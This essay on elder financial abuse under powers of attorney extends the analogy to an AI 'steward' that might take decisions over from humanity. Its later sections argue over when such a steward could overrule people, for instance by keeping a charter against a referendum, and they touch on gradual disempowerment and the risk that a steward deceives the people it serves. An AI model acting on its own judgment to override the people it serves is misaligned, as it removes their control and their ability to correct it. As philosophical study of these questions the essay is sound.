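Brooke Astor was a New York philanthropist with a fortune of about $185 million. Doctors had diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease by January 2001, when she was in her late nineties. Her son, Anthony Marshall, held her power of attorney and controlled her medical care.

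Much of what we know about Astor's household comes from Marshall's son, Philip, whose account appears in *Champion for Elder Justice* (2009) by AARP, an American organisation for older people. Astor's staff told Philip that Marshall had got her to agree to sell a favourite painting by misleading her into thinking she was going broke. Afterwards she kept asking, "Can I buy dresses now?" Marshall dismissed one employee after another, and in 2005 he closed the country house where she wanted to spend her last days.

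By then her will had changed too. According to the appeal ruling quoted by Courthouse News, Marshall pressed his mother's long-time lawyer to help him get a larger share. He then had another lawyer, Francis Morrissey, arrange her lawyer's dismissal, and used the power of attorney to appoint a replacement she had never met. In 2004, after a twenty-minute meeting with the new lawyer, she signed an amendment that gave Marshall the remainder of her estate outright and removed the requirement that any of it go to charity. Another amendment reduced the charities' money by about $5.75 million, and the jury found that Morrissey had forged her signature on it.

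Marshall also gave himself a retroactive pay rise for managing her money. He took more than $2 million according to the ruling, while AARP's article puts the rise at $1 million. He spent some of the money on a 55-foot yacht.

At the trial of Brooke Astor's son, the defence argued that she had wanted to reward him, and that jurors should consider only her state of mind during the brief meetings about her will. Most of the 72 prosecution witnesses couldn't describe her condition during those meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brooke Astor's son guilty of looting her estate*. They described dinner parties at which she failed to recognise close friends. Looking only at the signing would leave out how she came to be in a room with an unfamiliar lawyer, although the defence was right that people with dementia have better and worse hours.

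In October 2009 the jury convicted Marshall on 14 of 16 counts and Morrissey on all five, and both men received sentences of one to three years. An appeals court reversed one of Marshall's larceny convictions in 2013 but left his sentence unchanged. He served two months before getting medical parole, according to Fox Business' *Anthony Marshall, son convicted of looting philanthropist Brooke Astor's fortune, dies*.

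The jurors found that the two men knew Astor couldn't understand or consent to the changes. If she had still understood what she was signing, the case would have been much harder to prove, no matter how much her son controlled what she heard.

### What exposed him

Philip became suspicious in 2002, when he noticed the painting was missing from his grandmother's library. Her staff gradually began to talk to him, and he collected documents in a binder without being sure what they showed. In January 2006 he met Alice Perdue, a bookkeeper his father had fired, who explained how the poor care he had heard about was connected to the money.

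Philip took the binder to a law firm, which told him he couldn't afford to fight the man who controlled the Astor fortune. Two of Astor's rich friends, David Rockefeller and Annette de la Renta, then hired the same firm. Philip petitioned for a guardian, and newspaper reports about the case caught prosecutors' attention. Marshall settled the guardianship case by agreeing to repay $11 million in cash, jewellery and art, without admitting wrongdoing. He maintained that the elder abuse claims were unsubstantiated, according to ABC News' *Brooke Astor Trial Verdict Latest in Long Family Drama*. The trial judge kept the allegations of physical and psychological abuse out of the criminal case.

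It therefore took four years to expose Marshall, even though a painting that had sold for $10 million was missing and a Rockefeller could pay the lawyers. If an agent takes an old man's $80,000 in savings over three years, there may be nobody who both notices and can afford to act.

A power of attorney can also protect a dishonest agent from some charges. Freeman (2013), in *Signing Checks Pursuant to a Power of Attorney Cannot Amount to Forgery*, describes a New York case involving 40 cheques. The state's highest court held that the agent had not possessed forged documents, because he had authority to sign the principal's name. Prosecutors can still charge an agent with theft, as they did with Marshall, but they have to argue about what the money was for.

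### How much older people lose

AARP (2023) estimated that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation. Relatives, friends, carers and other people the victims know take $20.3 billion of this, and strangers take the rest. Victims report only $7.8 billion of the total to the authorities, according to InvestmentNews' *Seniors take $28.3 billion hit annually from financial exploitation, AARP finds* (2023).

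Most of the total is an estimate of unreported losses. AARP assumed that 87.5% of victims cheated by someone they know never report it, compared with a third of those cheated by a stranger. These rates imply reported losses of about $2.5 billion to people the victim knows and $5.3 billion to strangers. People the victim knows therefore account for about a third of reported losses but nearly three-quarters of the estimated total.

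That reversal depends on AARP's estimate that one in eight people abused by someone they know report the abuse. If one in four did, their losses would come to about $10 billion instead of $20.3 billion. If nearly one in three did, their losses would be about the same as losses to strangers.

The correction is surely in the right direction. Victims may be ashamed, and AARP suggests they may be least willing to report a relative. Someone with dementia may not know that anything is missing. But the rates measure the share of victims who report, not the share of stolen money that is reported, and large thefts may be reported more often than small ones.

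Estimates of how common this is vary even more. AARP's *How to Report Elder Financial Exploitation* gives a range from 3.5% to 20% of older adults. An AARP review of cost studies put the average loss at $120,000 per victim. These figures are hard to reconcile with AARP's annual estimate of total losses. If 3.5% of the roughly 80 million Americans over 60 lost $120,000 each, the total would be about $336 billion, twelve times that estimate. Some of the studies may count losses over several years, and the average probably also comes from unusually large cases.

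AARP reports that a US Treasury agency found that criminals stole or tried to steal more than $27 billion from people aged 60 and over in the year to June 2023. This figure includes failed attempts, so it doesn't confirm AARP's estimate of $28.3 billion, though the two are close. None of these totals separates relatives from friends and paid carers, or shows how much agents took under a power of attorney.

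### Limits on gifts, second agents and shared accounts

Under the model act, an agent can't give away the principal's property or change who inherits a pension unless the document expressly allows it. An agent who isn't the principal's spouse, parent, child or other direct relative also needs explicit permission to make gifts to herself. This would stop a neighbour from treating a general power as permission to take the car. It does less to restrain Ingrid, because once Tomas has allowed gifts, she can make them to herself as long as she meets her other duties.

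Marshall's case shows how an agent can get around limits on gifts. On appeal, he argued that the law at the time had let him make unlimited gifts to himself. The court answered that the charge was about his pay, not gifts. Because an agent is normally entitled to reasonable pay, a thief may find it easier to take money as salary than as a gift. Limits on gifts also wouldn't have stopped Astor from signing the new will herself.

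Under the model act, two agents can each act alone unless the document requires them to agree, so naming a second agent is a weaker check than it seems. As the second agent, Ingrid's brother would have no duty to monitor her and would have to act only if he actually knew of a breach, so he would be safer not looking. NCCUSL advises against naming two agents, partly because they may fight for control of an incapacitated principal, and recommends one agent and a successor instead.

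For most families, it is probably better to have the agent send accounts to somebody else. Tomas could require Ingrid to send his bank statements to her brother every three months. She has to keep records anyway, so this is little extra work for her, and he doesn't have to approve each payment. NCCUSL decided against making this the default because it thought principals should control who sees their finances. In the Astor case, a bookkeeper who understood the payments was decisive, but only after she had lost her job. Shared accounts also fail if nobody reads them, and they can't show unmet wants, such as Tomas's wish for better shoes.

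### Banks and registers

A bank may see a suspicious payment before the family does, but the model act mostly encourages banks to cooperate with agents. A bank that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith is protected if the agent turns out to be dishonest. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the agent's legal costs. The drafters were responding to the 2002 survey, in which 63% of lawyers reported occasional difficulty getting powers of attorney accepted and another 17% reported frequent difficulty.

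The bank can refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent may be abusing the principal and reports this to the local protection agency. However, under the act, a bank is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows, so a cashier who has never met Tomas may accept a document that worried her colleague the week before.

Since 2018, American brokerage firms have also been able to hold a suspicious withdrawal from the account of a customer aged 65 or over, for an initial period of up to 15 business days. A hold allows time to call the family before $40,000 is sent abroad, but it is much less likely to catch an agent who takes $600 a month and describes it as housekeeping expenses.

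In England and Wales, nobody can use a lasting power of attorney until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, has registered it. Anyone can ask the office to search the register, so a worried niece can find out who has authority over her uncle's money and report a concern. Registration makes it harder to use a power of attorney in secret, but the office doesn't routinely check what the attorney spends. Denzil Lush, a retired senior judge of the Court of Protection, said in 2017 that he would never sign one. He preferred deputies, whom the court appoints and supervises.

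### When the court appoints the thief

A court can supervise more closely than any bank can. It can remove an agent, appoint a guardian, require a bond and demand annual accounts. In Astor's case, the judge made a bank the guardian of her property and de la Renta the guardian of her personal welfare, according to The New York Sun's *Astor Case Settlement*. The advantage of this division is that the person who chose Astor's nurses had nothing to gain from choosing cheap ones.

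But guardians steal too. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians over two decades. In 20 closed cases, it found that guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The GAO picked these cases and said it couldn't determine how widespread the problem was, so its findings don't show whether guardians are more or less honest than agents.

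In these cases, courts appointed guardians without checking them properly and then failed to monitor them. The GAO also tested state screening by applying for guardian certification in four states under false identities, one with bad credit and another with a dead person's Social Security number. None of the four states caught the deception.

A bad guardian can be harder to escape than a bad agent. Tomas chose Ingrid and could dismiss her while he had capacity, but someone under guardianship usually has to persuade the court to remove the guardian it appointed. In 2019 a Nevada judge sentenced April Parks, a professional guardian, to between 16 and 40 years in prison for exploiting people whom the courts had placed in her care.

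### The cost to honest carers

Suppose a hospital wants to discharge Tomas on Thursday, and a good nursing home will hold a room for him until Monday if Ingrid pays a $6,000 deposit. Her brother has to sign too, but he is hiking without a phone. The bank has never seen the power of attorney, and the model act gives it seven business days to accept the document or ask for more information. Tomas may lose the room even though nobody has done anything wrong.

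Court supervision costs more still. Ingrid would have to pay for lawyers and annual accounts, probably out of her father's savings, and if those are small, the protection could cost him more than a modest theft would. Durable powers of attorney became popular largely because they let families avoid court supervision. Strict rules may also discourage the carers we most want, since a conscientious daughter with a job may decline a role that requires her to account for every bus fare.

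The sensible compromise is to check large decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling a house, changing a will or making gifts to the agent, but not everyday shopping. A rule could require Ingrid to tell someone outside the family a week before any large sale, except in an emergency. If Marshall had faced such a rule, someone might have told his mother, before she agreed to sell her painting, that she wasn't going broke.

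## Whether humanity would be incapable or only outmatched

Ingrid can take over her father's bank account because he can no longer follow a bank statement. While he could, he was free to ignore her advice, even though she was quicker with figures. An AI steward would be far quicker than any of us, but that alone would only put humanity in the position of Tomas at eighty-three, who knew much less than his surgeon and still made the final decision.

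People can be outmatched by a steward at making a decision and still be capable of making it. Let C be people's ability to make a particular decision, T the ability the decision demands, and A the steward's ability to make it. People have capacity for the decision if C is at least T, whatever A is.

Suppose a country has to decide whether to accept a new design for its electricity grid. The scores below are invented, and nobody could really measure these abilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

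| What has changed | C | T | A | Can people decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 60 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Only A has risen | 60 | 50 | 95 | Yes |
| A has risen and C has fallen | 45 | 50 | 95 | No |
| A and T have risen | 60 | 70 | 95 | No |

If only A rises, people undergo relative diminishment, which means becoming less able than someone else without losing any ability. They can still judge the grid as well as before. If C falls, they undergo absolute diminishment, which means losing abilities. Absolute diminishment doesn't always make people incapable. If C had fallen only to 52, they would be worse at the decision but still able to make it.

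In the last row, people can't follow the decision because AI systems now run the grid in a way that is much harder to understand. People's own abilities haven't declined.

A steward could easily overestimate T, though. Tomas could decide about his operation without knowing how to repair an artery, as long as he understood what the operation might do to him. Voters can similarly choose between cheaper electricity and fewer power cuts without knowing how a grid balances its load. T rises above C only if the likely consequences become too hard to explain to them.

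### Wikler's farm and city

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler discussed whether the state may restrict the choices of adults with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good. If the justification is that other adults are more intelligent, competence is relative, and beings far more intelligent than us could treat us as wards for the same reason. They would have no such right over most adults if competence is instead a threshold, set by the ability a person needs to run their own life, because most adults are above it.

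The threshold view is less reassuring if the threshold depends on how society is arranged. Wikler returned to this in a later book chapter, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009). Wikler writes that people with mild intellectual disabilities often don't seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, so they need supervision there and lose some of their rights. He then asks whether people engineered to be much smarter would be within their rights to restrict the rest of us, presumably with good intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes."

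Capacity still depends on C and T, but T depends on who designs the institutions. If cleverer beings design them, T may rise along with A.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes a political case. We think it is permissible to have democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand. By the same reasoning, "superenhanced" beings might be entitled to introduce political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary humans to take part in. Douglas adds that this might harm ordinary humans even if it were permissible, because excluding them would have become permissible.

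*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues against Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones but doesn't let enhanced people restrict normal ones. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, likewise holds that a gap in competence probably doesn't justify interfering with someone unless that person is also below some threshold. Both arguments count against a steward whose only justification is its greater intelligence. They are weaker against one that has already made the world harder to understand, because ordinary people might then be below the threshold.

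A better objection is that this steward caused the problem. The city suits most of its residents, which is presumably why a minority can't insist that everyone go back to the farm. In a world run by AI, nearly every human would be in the minority's position, so the extra complexity would need some other justification, such as much better medicine. Even then, the steward would be like the driver who took the injured hiker into the desert and can't justify running her life by pointing out that she is lost.

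Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, doubted that there is a natural threshold between childhood and adulthood. He found no characteristic that clearly separates adults from children, bears on whether they can run their own lives, and appears at about twenty-one. Most children can talk and move about competently by six, while reasoning improves too gradually to mark a clear line. He also foresaw that a more complex civilisation might leave most adults in the position children are in now, so that a few farsighted people could claim the right to restrain them.

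Schrag nonetheless recommended keeping a firm line between adults and children. He thought paternalism towards adults would almost certainly turn into exploitation, because the rulers would lack a parent's natural sympathy for the people they ruled. This argument is about what happens when people abandon the line, and it doesn't show that the line marks a real difference. But it may be the more useful argument here, since it holds even if nobody can say exactly what T is.

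### Humanity isn't one patient

A doctor can test whether Tomas understands an operation, but nobody can test humanity this way. Most people don't understand electricity grids well, but they get by because they rely on engineers they trust. Humanity's C should therefore be what people can manage together, including their experts, rather than an average of individual scores.

Estlund rejects the idea that a nation is a single agent with a right to govern itself. Even if such an agent existed, he argues, its self-government wouldn't make any individual member self-governing. He is more interested in whether people have equal legal power over each other. In a democracy, no one has legal power over another person that the other doesn't also have over them. Rule by a steward would end this equality.

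Estlund doesn't think that objection is decisive. A large enough gap in competence might override a right against being ruled in this way, much as it overrides the right against paternalism in the case of young children. Political decisions also affect other people. Tomas mainly risks his own life when he refuses surgery, but voters who approve a dangerous reactor also risk their neighbours' lives. A steward might therefore have a stronger case for overruling voters than a surgeon has for overruling a patient. Estlund claims only that defenders of democracy need an answer to this challenge, and doesn't deny that they have one.

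People's inability to make one decision wouldn't justify taking over their other decisions. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that limited guardianship laws can give people with intellectual disabilities more freedom than an all-or-nothing test of competence does, without sacrificing the protection they need. By analogy, people who could no longer understand the power grid could still decide how to run their schools.

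### Losing skills and losing interest

People might also become incapable because C falls. Stuart Russell warned of this enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* (2019). As machines do more of the work, people have less reason to learn how to do it, and they become what Russell calls "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". His remedy is cultural as well as technical and includes encouraging people to value autonomy and ability.

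Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. On this account, the worst loss would be of the capacity to care, meaning the capacity to find that things matter and to involve oneself in them. Rousse breaks it down into four skills that need practice:

1. Receptivity is being drawn to something before calculating its usefulness, as in falling in love. A dating app that presents a ready-made menu of partners leaves less room for this.
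2. Articulation is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words other people can take up. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women to organise against mistreatment at work.
3. Commitment under uncertainty is staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee.
4. Coordination is looking after shared concerns through requests and promises, and repairing things when somebody breaks a promise.

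Rousse worries that people will get less practice at these skills if AI drafts their letters, recommends the best option and arranges their meetings.

This would be a more serious loss than the one Russell describes. A passenger who can't steer may still want to see Norway and can tell the crew to go there, but if nothing matters to her, she has no destination to give them. Russell's passengers could still value things, which was Jaworska's condition for a patient with dementia to keep her authority. In the extreme case, Rousse's passengers could not.

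Rousse's argument is conceptual, though, and includes no measurements. A woman who lets software arrange her meetings might spend the time she saves singing in a choir, and end up caring about more things. People have also long used secretaries and matchmakers without obviously losing interest in life. The worry is stronger if AI takes over all four skills at once, because people would have fewer places to practise them.

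### Losing power while keeping ability

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, even if no AI seizes power.

Competition could drive the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a similar scenario from Critch and Russell (2023), in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. A firm that kept people in charge would presumably lose business, even if all its competitors would also have liked to keep people in charge.

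This is mainly an argument about power, and people can lose power while C and T stay the same. A shareholder whose stake shrinks from 60% to 2% may understand the company as well as ever but lose every vote. Being ignored by institutions doesn't make people incapable, just as Ingrid having the car keys doesn't make Tomas unable to choose where to go.

But disempowerment could later lead to incapacity. People who never decide anything important get no practice at it, so C may fall. Institutions that deal mostly with machines have little reason to remain understandable to people, so T may rise.

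*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one, pointing out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs defending because AI depends on chip factories, investors and working governments. If the process damages these, it might slow itself down.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

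Some of the most direct evidence about losing skills through AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor often looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that draws a box around suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If the patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to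 10.5 percentage points.

However, the patients in the two periods may have differed, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. If staff saved the software for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the rate among everyone else would fall even if no doctor lost skill. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences the researchers recorded. The study was also too short to rule out seasonal changes.

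A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

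| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often, five more often, and two about as often as before.

This is only partly reassuring. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help them find more polyps, so they may hardly have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and their ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

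The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be temporary and disappear some time after the software does. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test their doctors without the software during the middle phase, so we don't know whether these doctors ever lost a skill that they then regained. (Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection didn't decline after the software arrived, though the doctors were gaining experience throughout.)

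Both studies concern one visual skill. They make it plausible that C can fall for a particular task within months, but they are weak evidence about whether people would lose the ability to judge a policy or run a country.

### Why lost skills aren't like dementia

Ingrid can't teach Tomas to follow a bank statement again, because the disease has damaged the brain he would need to relearn it. A doctor who has become somewhat worse at spotting polyps has no such damage, so she can practise and may well regain her skill.

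Children also don't inherit their parents' lack of practice. Even if every adult forgot how to run a power station, babies born the following year would be as able to learn as babies born in 1950. Tomas has no equivalent. Humanity's absolute diminishment could be deep and still last only one generation, so long as someone taught the next.

Relearning how to run power stations may not be easy, because each new generation starts with no knowledge of the job. While some retired engineers are still alive, people can ask them what the manuals leave out. A century later, people might have to learn from the steward, which would then control what they knew about how to manage without it. The loss Rousse describes could be harder still to reverse, because people who had stopped caring about anything might see no reason to relearn, and might not raise children who saw one.

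Relearning also doesn't help when T rises. If the steward has redesigned the grid, people who master the old one still won't understand the choice they face. Somebody has to make the new grid simpler or explain it better.

### Restoring ability before taking over

English law presumes that Tomas has capacity, and others must try to help him decide before they decide for him. When someone has dementia, a surrogate often has to decide because waiting won't help. Help is much more likely to work for humanity, so the steward's first duty would be to restore people's ability to decide.

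What this requires depends on why people can't decide:

- If only A has risen, people still have capacity. The steward may advise them, but it has no claim to overrule them on the ground that they are incapable.
- If C has fallen, the steward should teach people and give them back work to practise on.
- If T has risen, it should simplify the institutions or explain the choice in terms people can follow.

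In the meantime, some decisions can't wait. If a transformer fails tonight and nobody else can repair it, the steward should repair it. A decision about whether to close every hydroelectric dam in the country can probably wait five years while people learn enough to make it. When the steward has to act, it should prefer options that people can reverse.

Waiting does harm, possibly a great deal. Suppose the steward knows that a new grid would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, but people would need five years to understand why. Ten thousand people might die in the meantime. The steward could still offer them a simpler choice by telling them about the deaths and asking whether they want to delegate the decision. Someone can have the capacity to delegate a decision without having the capacity to make it. Tomas, for example, might have known that he trusted Ingrid with his money long after he stopped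 understanding interest rates.

Capable people might also choose not to relearn a skill. Most of us can't repair an electrical transformer and don't feel diminished by it, because somebody else can. It would be riskier if no human could, but people might still accept that risk to free themselves from dull work. A steward that forced everyone to study electrical engineering would be overriding that choice, even if it meant to protect their right to make their own decisions.

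People should be allowed help when their capacity is tested, as Tomas is allowed his hearing aid. If they can follow a decision when an AI explains it, they should count as able to make it. But the widower whose carer controlled everything he heard also made decisions that were sensible given what she told him. Explanations should therefore come from more than one source, at least one of them independent of the steward.

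The steward also shouldn't be the only judge of whether people pass, since it gains authority if they fail, and outsiders often misjudge lives unlike their own. People could test themselves, as the Norwegian doctors did, by working without the steward for a while. One region could run its grid unaided for a week each year, with the steward ready to step in before a hospital lost power. If the engineers struggled, they would at least learn which skills to practise while some of them still remembered them.

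## Weighing humanity's past wishes against its present welfare

A week without the steward might show that people can no longer run their own power grid, but that wouldn't mean they mind. They may be glad to leave such things to the steward, even if their ancestors asked it never to take them over.

Suppose a generation adopts a charter under which only people may convict someone of a crime, order an attack, or decide who has children and which genes those children get. The steward agrees to uphold it. Two hundred years later, the founders' descendants are healthy and content, but they aren't competent to make these decisions. Their judges sign verdicts they can't explain, and their generals have never planned a military operation. In a referendum, nine in ten of them ask the steward to drop the charter.

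### A directive that nobody alive signed

Dworkin would have followed Margo's directive because it was a decision about her own life, whereas the charter's founders were shaping other people's lives. No hospital would honour a refusal of surgery that Tomas's great-great-grandfather had made on Tomas's behalf. Dementia may have weakened the links between Margo and her earlier self, but the founders never had such links to their descendants.

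The charter worked like an advance directive, with authority over the founders until the last of them died. If they had grown old and lazy under the steward's care and asked it to take over the courts, the steward could have reminded them of their own earlier decision.

The descendants also have their own opinions about how their society should go. Although they can't conduct a fraud trial, they can value things and think about their lives as a whole, so their present choices count even on Dworkin's demanding view.

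Precedent autonomy therefore gives the steward almost no reason to keep the charter. The charter might still bind people as a law, because nearly everyone lives under laws they never agreed to.

### Nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that old laws lose their authority. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he claimed that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. Usufruct is the right to use something and profit from it without using it up.

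Jefferson calculated how long a law could last. He assumed that a majority can bind a society only while that majority is alive. Using a French table of ages at death, he worked out that half the adults living at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded to nineteen years. He argued that every law and constitution expires after that, and that enforcing it longer is an act of force. On this view, the charter would still be in force only if the founders' successors had adopted it again ten times.

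Jefferson's principle that each generation holds the world in usufruct limits what the descendants can ask for, even though it seems to free them completely. One of his examples was a generation of Frenchmen who borrow money from Genoa, squander it, and promise that their successors will pay 12.5% a year forever. He thought the successors would owe nothing. If the descendants gave up human courts for good, they would have an easier life, but their grandchildren would inherit a world in which nobody could start the courts again. Under Jefferson's principle, the descendants can let the steward run the courts for a time but can't give them up permanently.

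Jefferson also considered the objection that laws don't need expiry dates because people can always repeal the ones they dislike. He thought repeal was a poor substitute because people can't easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. Repeal would be even harder against a steward that runs the courts. An expiry date would require the steward to ask people for a renewal.

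### What the dead built

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison argued that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and whoever enjoys the improvements owes them a debt and can settle it only by carrying out the wishes they attached to their work. Some public debts, such as those taken on to fight off an invader, also benefit people not yet born. Madison added that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits.

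Suppose the founders spent forty years building a sea wall and left instructions for its upkeep. People who live behind the wall have a reason to follow the instructions, and to build the last section if the founders didn't finish it. Each generation inherited the wall on the understanding that they would pass it on.

The charter may have a stronger claim than this. The founders presumably built the steward, or allowed it to take charge, on condition that people kept running the courts. Their descendants enjoy the health and comfort that the steward provides, so the charter looks like a wish attached to an improvement. But Madison's limit still applies, and if human courts regularly jail innocent people, the burden of honoring the charter may have outgrown the benefit.

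Madison also argued that people tacitly agree to old laws when they don't object to them. This could explain why the charter bound people through two centuries in which nobody complained, but not why it would still bind them after nine in ten have voted against it. His arguments therefore show that the steward shouldn't drop the charter lightly, and perhaps that the living have a duty to keep it for later generations, who would have received the courts next, but they don't justify enforcing it forever against almost everyone.

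### Substituted judgment for a species

If the directive doesn't settle the matter, a surrogate would next ask what the patient would choose. The steward could ask the same about the founders. If they reserved the courts because early AI judges made crude mistakes, their reason no longer applies, much like Tomas's fear of months in hospital. The reason still applies if they thought people should answer only to each other.

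The steward should ask what living people would choose if they understood courts, war and reproduction well enough to decide, because they are in its care and the founders are not. Relatives correctly predict a single patient's choices only about two times in three, and the steward would have to predict the choices of a whole society.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something very like substituted judgment for all of humanity. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't really helped him. If Fred knew the facts, he would choose box B, and that choice is a simple case of what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

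For humanity, Yudkowsky would have an AI work out what people would want if four things were true of them. Applied to the charter, they would be roughly these:

1. They knew more, including how often human and AI judges convict the innocent.
2. They thought faster, and so might notice options they had missed, such as human juries with AI clerks.
3. They were more the people they wished they were. Someone who is ashamed of being lazy would choose as if he were less lazy.
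4. They had grown up farther together, so that they reached their views by arguing with each other and not alone.

The AI would then act only where the resulting wishes agree. Strong, settled wishes count for more than weak, confused ones, so agreement isn't a simple majority. Yudkowsky thought a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a muddled one held by 60%. So if nine in ten of the descendants mildly want less bother and one in ten care deeply about being judged by other people, the referendum doesn't show that humanity wants the charter dropped.

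Where wishes don't converge, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open and wait. If wishes are too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, since humanity may not want anything in this sense. He also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, though he decided in the same paper that this rule might not belong in the AI's starting procedure because it could make the procedure too hard to improve. For the charter, leaving options open would mean keeping human courts in some form, since people can close a court later much more easily than they can rebuild one.

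Yudkowsky starts from the wishes of everyone now living, so the founders have a say only through descendants who care about them. He worried that extrapolating from the mind of an infant or a person with Alzheimer's disease alone might never produce a wish to be rescued. This was one reason he combined everyone's wishes, so that other people's concern for such individuals could count. Critics have complained that this leaves animals and possible digital minds dependent on human goodwill. Here the most important people left out are the unborn, whose genes are the subject of the charter's third part.

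He also asked whether past generations should have a veto over future ones. Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Founders who saw a society without human judges might be just as horrified and just as wrong. But their descendants could be the ones who are wrong, and we can't tell from this example which group is.

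A later criticism concerns how to combine conflicting wishes. One suggestion was to let the extrapolated people bargain, and make a random person dictator if they failed to agree. In 2023 Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. If 1% of people would use total power to torment everyone else, the other 99% would concede a great deal to avoid a 1% chance of that happening. Yudkowsky accepted the objection.

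The proposal also has a problem when people disagree with their own extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky thought that among humans, a person who has heard the argument and still says no should have the final say. Nobody, in his view, should believe a politician who claims to be following that person's volition while the person protests. He relaxed this for a superintelligence, which could predict people's wishes far better than a politician can. But a superintelligent steward could also deceive people far better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the approach only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets, and the descendants cannot check whether that confidence was justified.

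Yudkowsky's paper also contains a more modest idea, which is to separate conclusions that people would readily accept once explained from those they would need years of education to accept or would find incomprehensible. The steward could offer its prediction to the descendants as advice and act only if they accept it.

### Grounds for refusing

A surrogate who can't work out what someone would choose decides based on that person's best interests instead. The descendants' contentment counts heavily by this standard, but they are content under the charter, so their contentment doesn't show that they would be better off without it. The steward needs a reason whether it grants the request or refuses it.

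Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, lists four grounds on which a carer might refuse a request. He is discussing parents and present-day machines, but each ground can also be applied to the charter.

The carer may have aims of its own. A parent, for example, doesn't want her child electrocuted, even if the child wants to stick something in the socket. This is a poor reason for a steward to overrule adults, who never agreed to live by its preferences. Christian also mentions language models that refuse to help someone build a bomb because other people would object. That is a better reason, and it applies here because the one in ten who voted no will also have to live under the new courts.

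A carer may also act for the person's future self, who will be glad that somebody limited the sweets. This justification is stronger for humanity than for Margo, who won't recover, because people born later can still learn law. But their gratitude would be weak evidence that the steward had been right, because the steward would have raised them.

Christian's third candidate is that people's goals conflict and the carer serves the higher ones. If the descendants celebrate Charter Day every year and tell their children that nobody should be judged by a machine, then their vote conflicts with something they still value. But if only the steward considers people judging one another a higher purpose, then the steward again has aims of its own.

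Finally, a carer may consider what is good for people as well as what they want. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking are distinct systems in the brain. A man can want to watch another TV episode at two in the morning and not enjoy it much. The descendants might want to stop sitting on juries and then miss having a say when a neighbour is on trial. The steward can't learn this from the referendum, but it could by closing the courts in one region for a year.

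Christian also proposes that good care requires accepting people as they are and empowering them to look after each other and eventually to do without care. He illustrates the first requirement with E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine feeds and houses everyone but destroys any infant likely to grow too strong, because a strong person wouldn't be happy in its small rooms. Ray Bradbury's *The Veldt* (1950) illustrates the second. In it, a father removes the machine that paints pictures so that his son will learn to paint, and the boy protests that he wants only to look, listen and smell.

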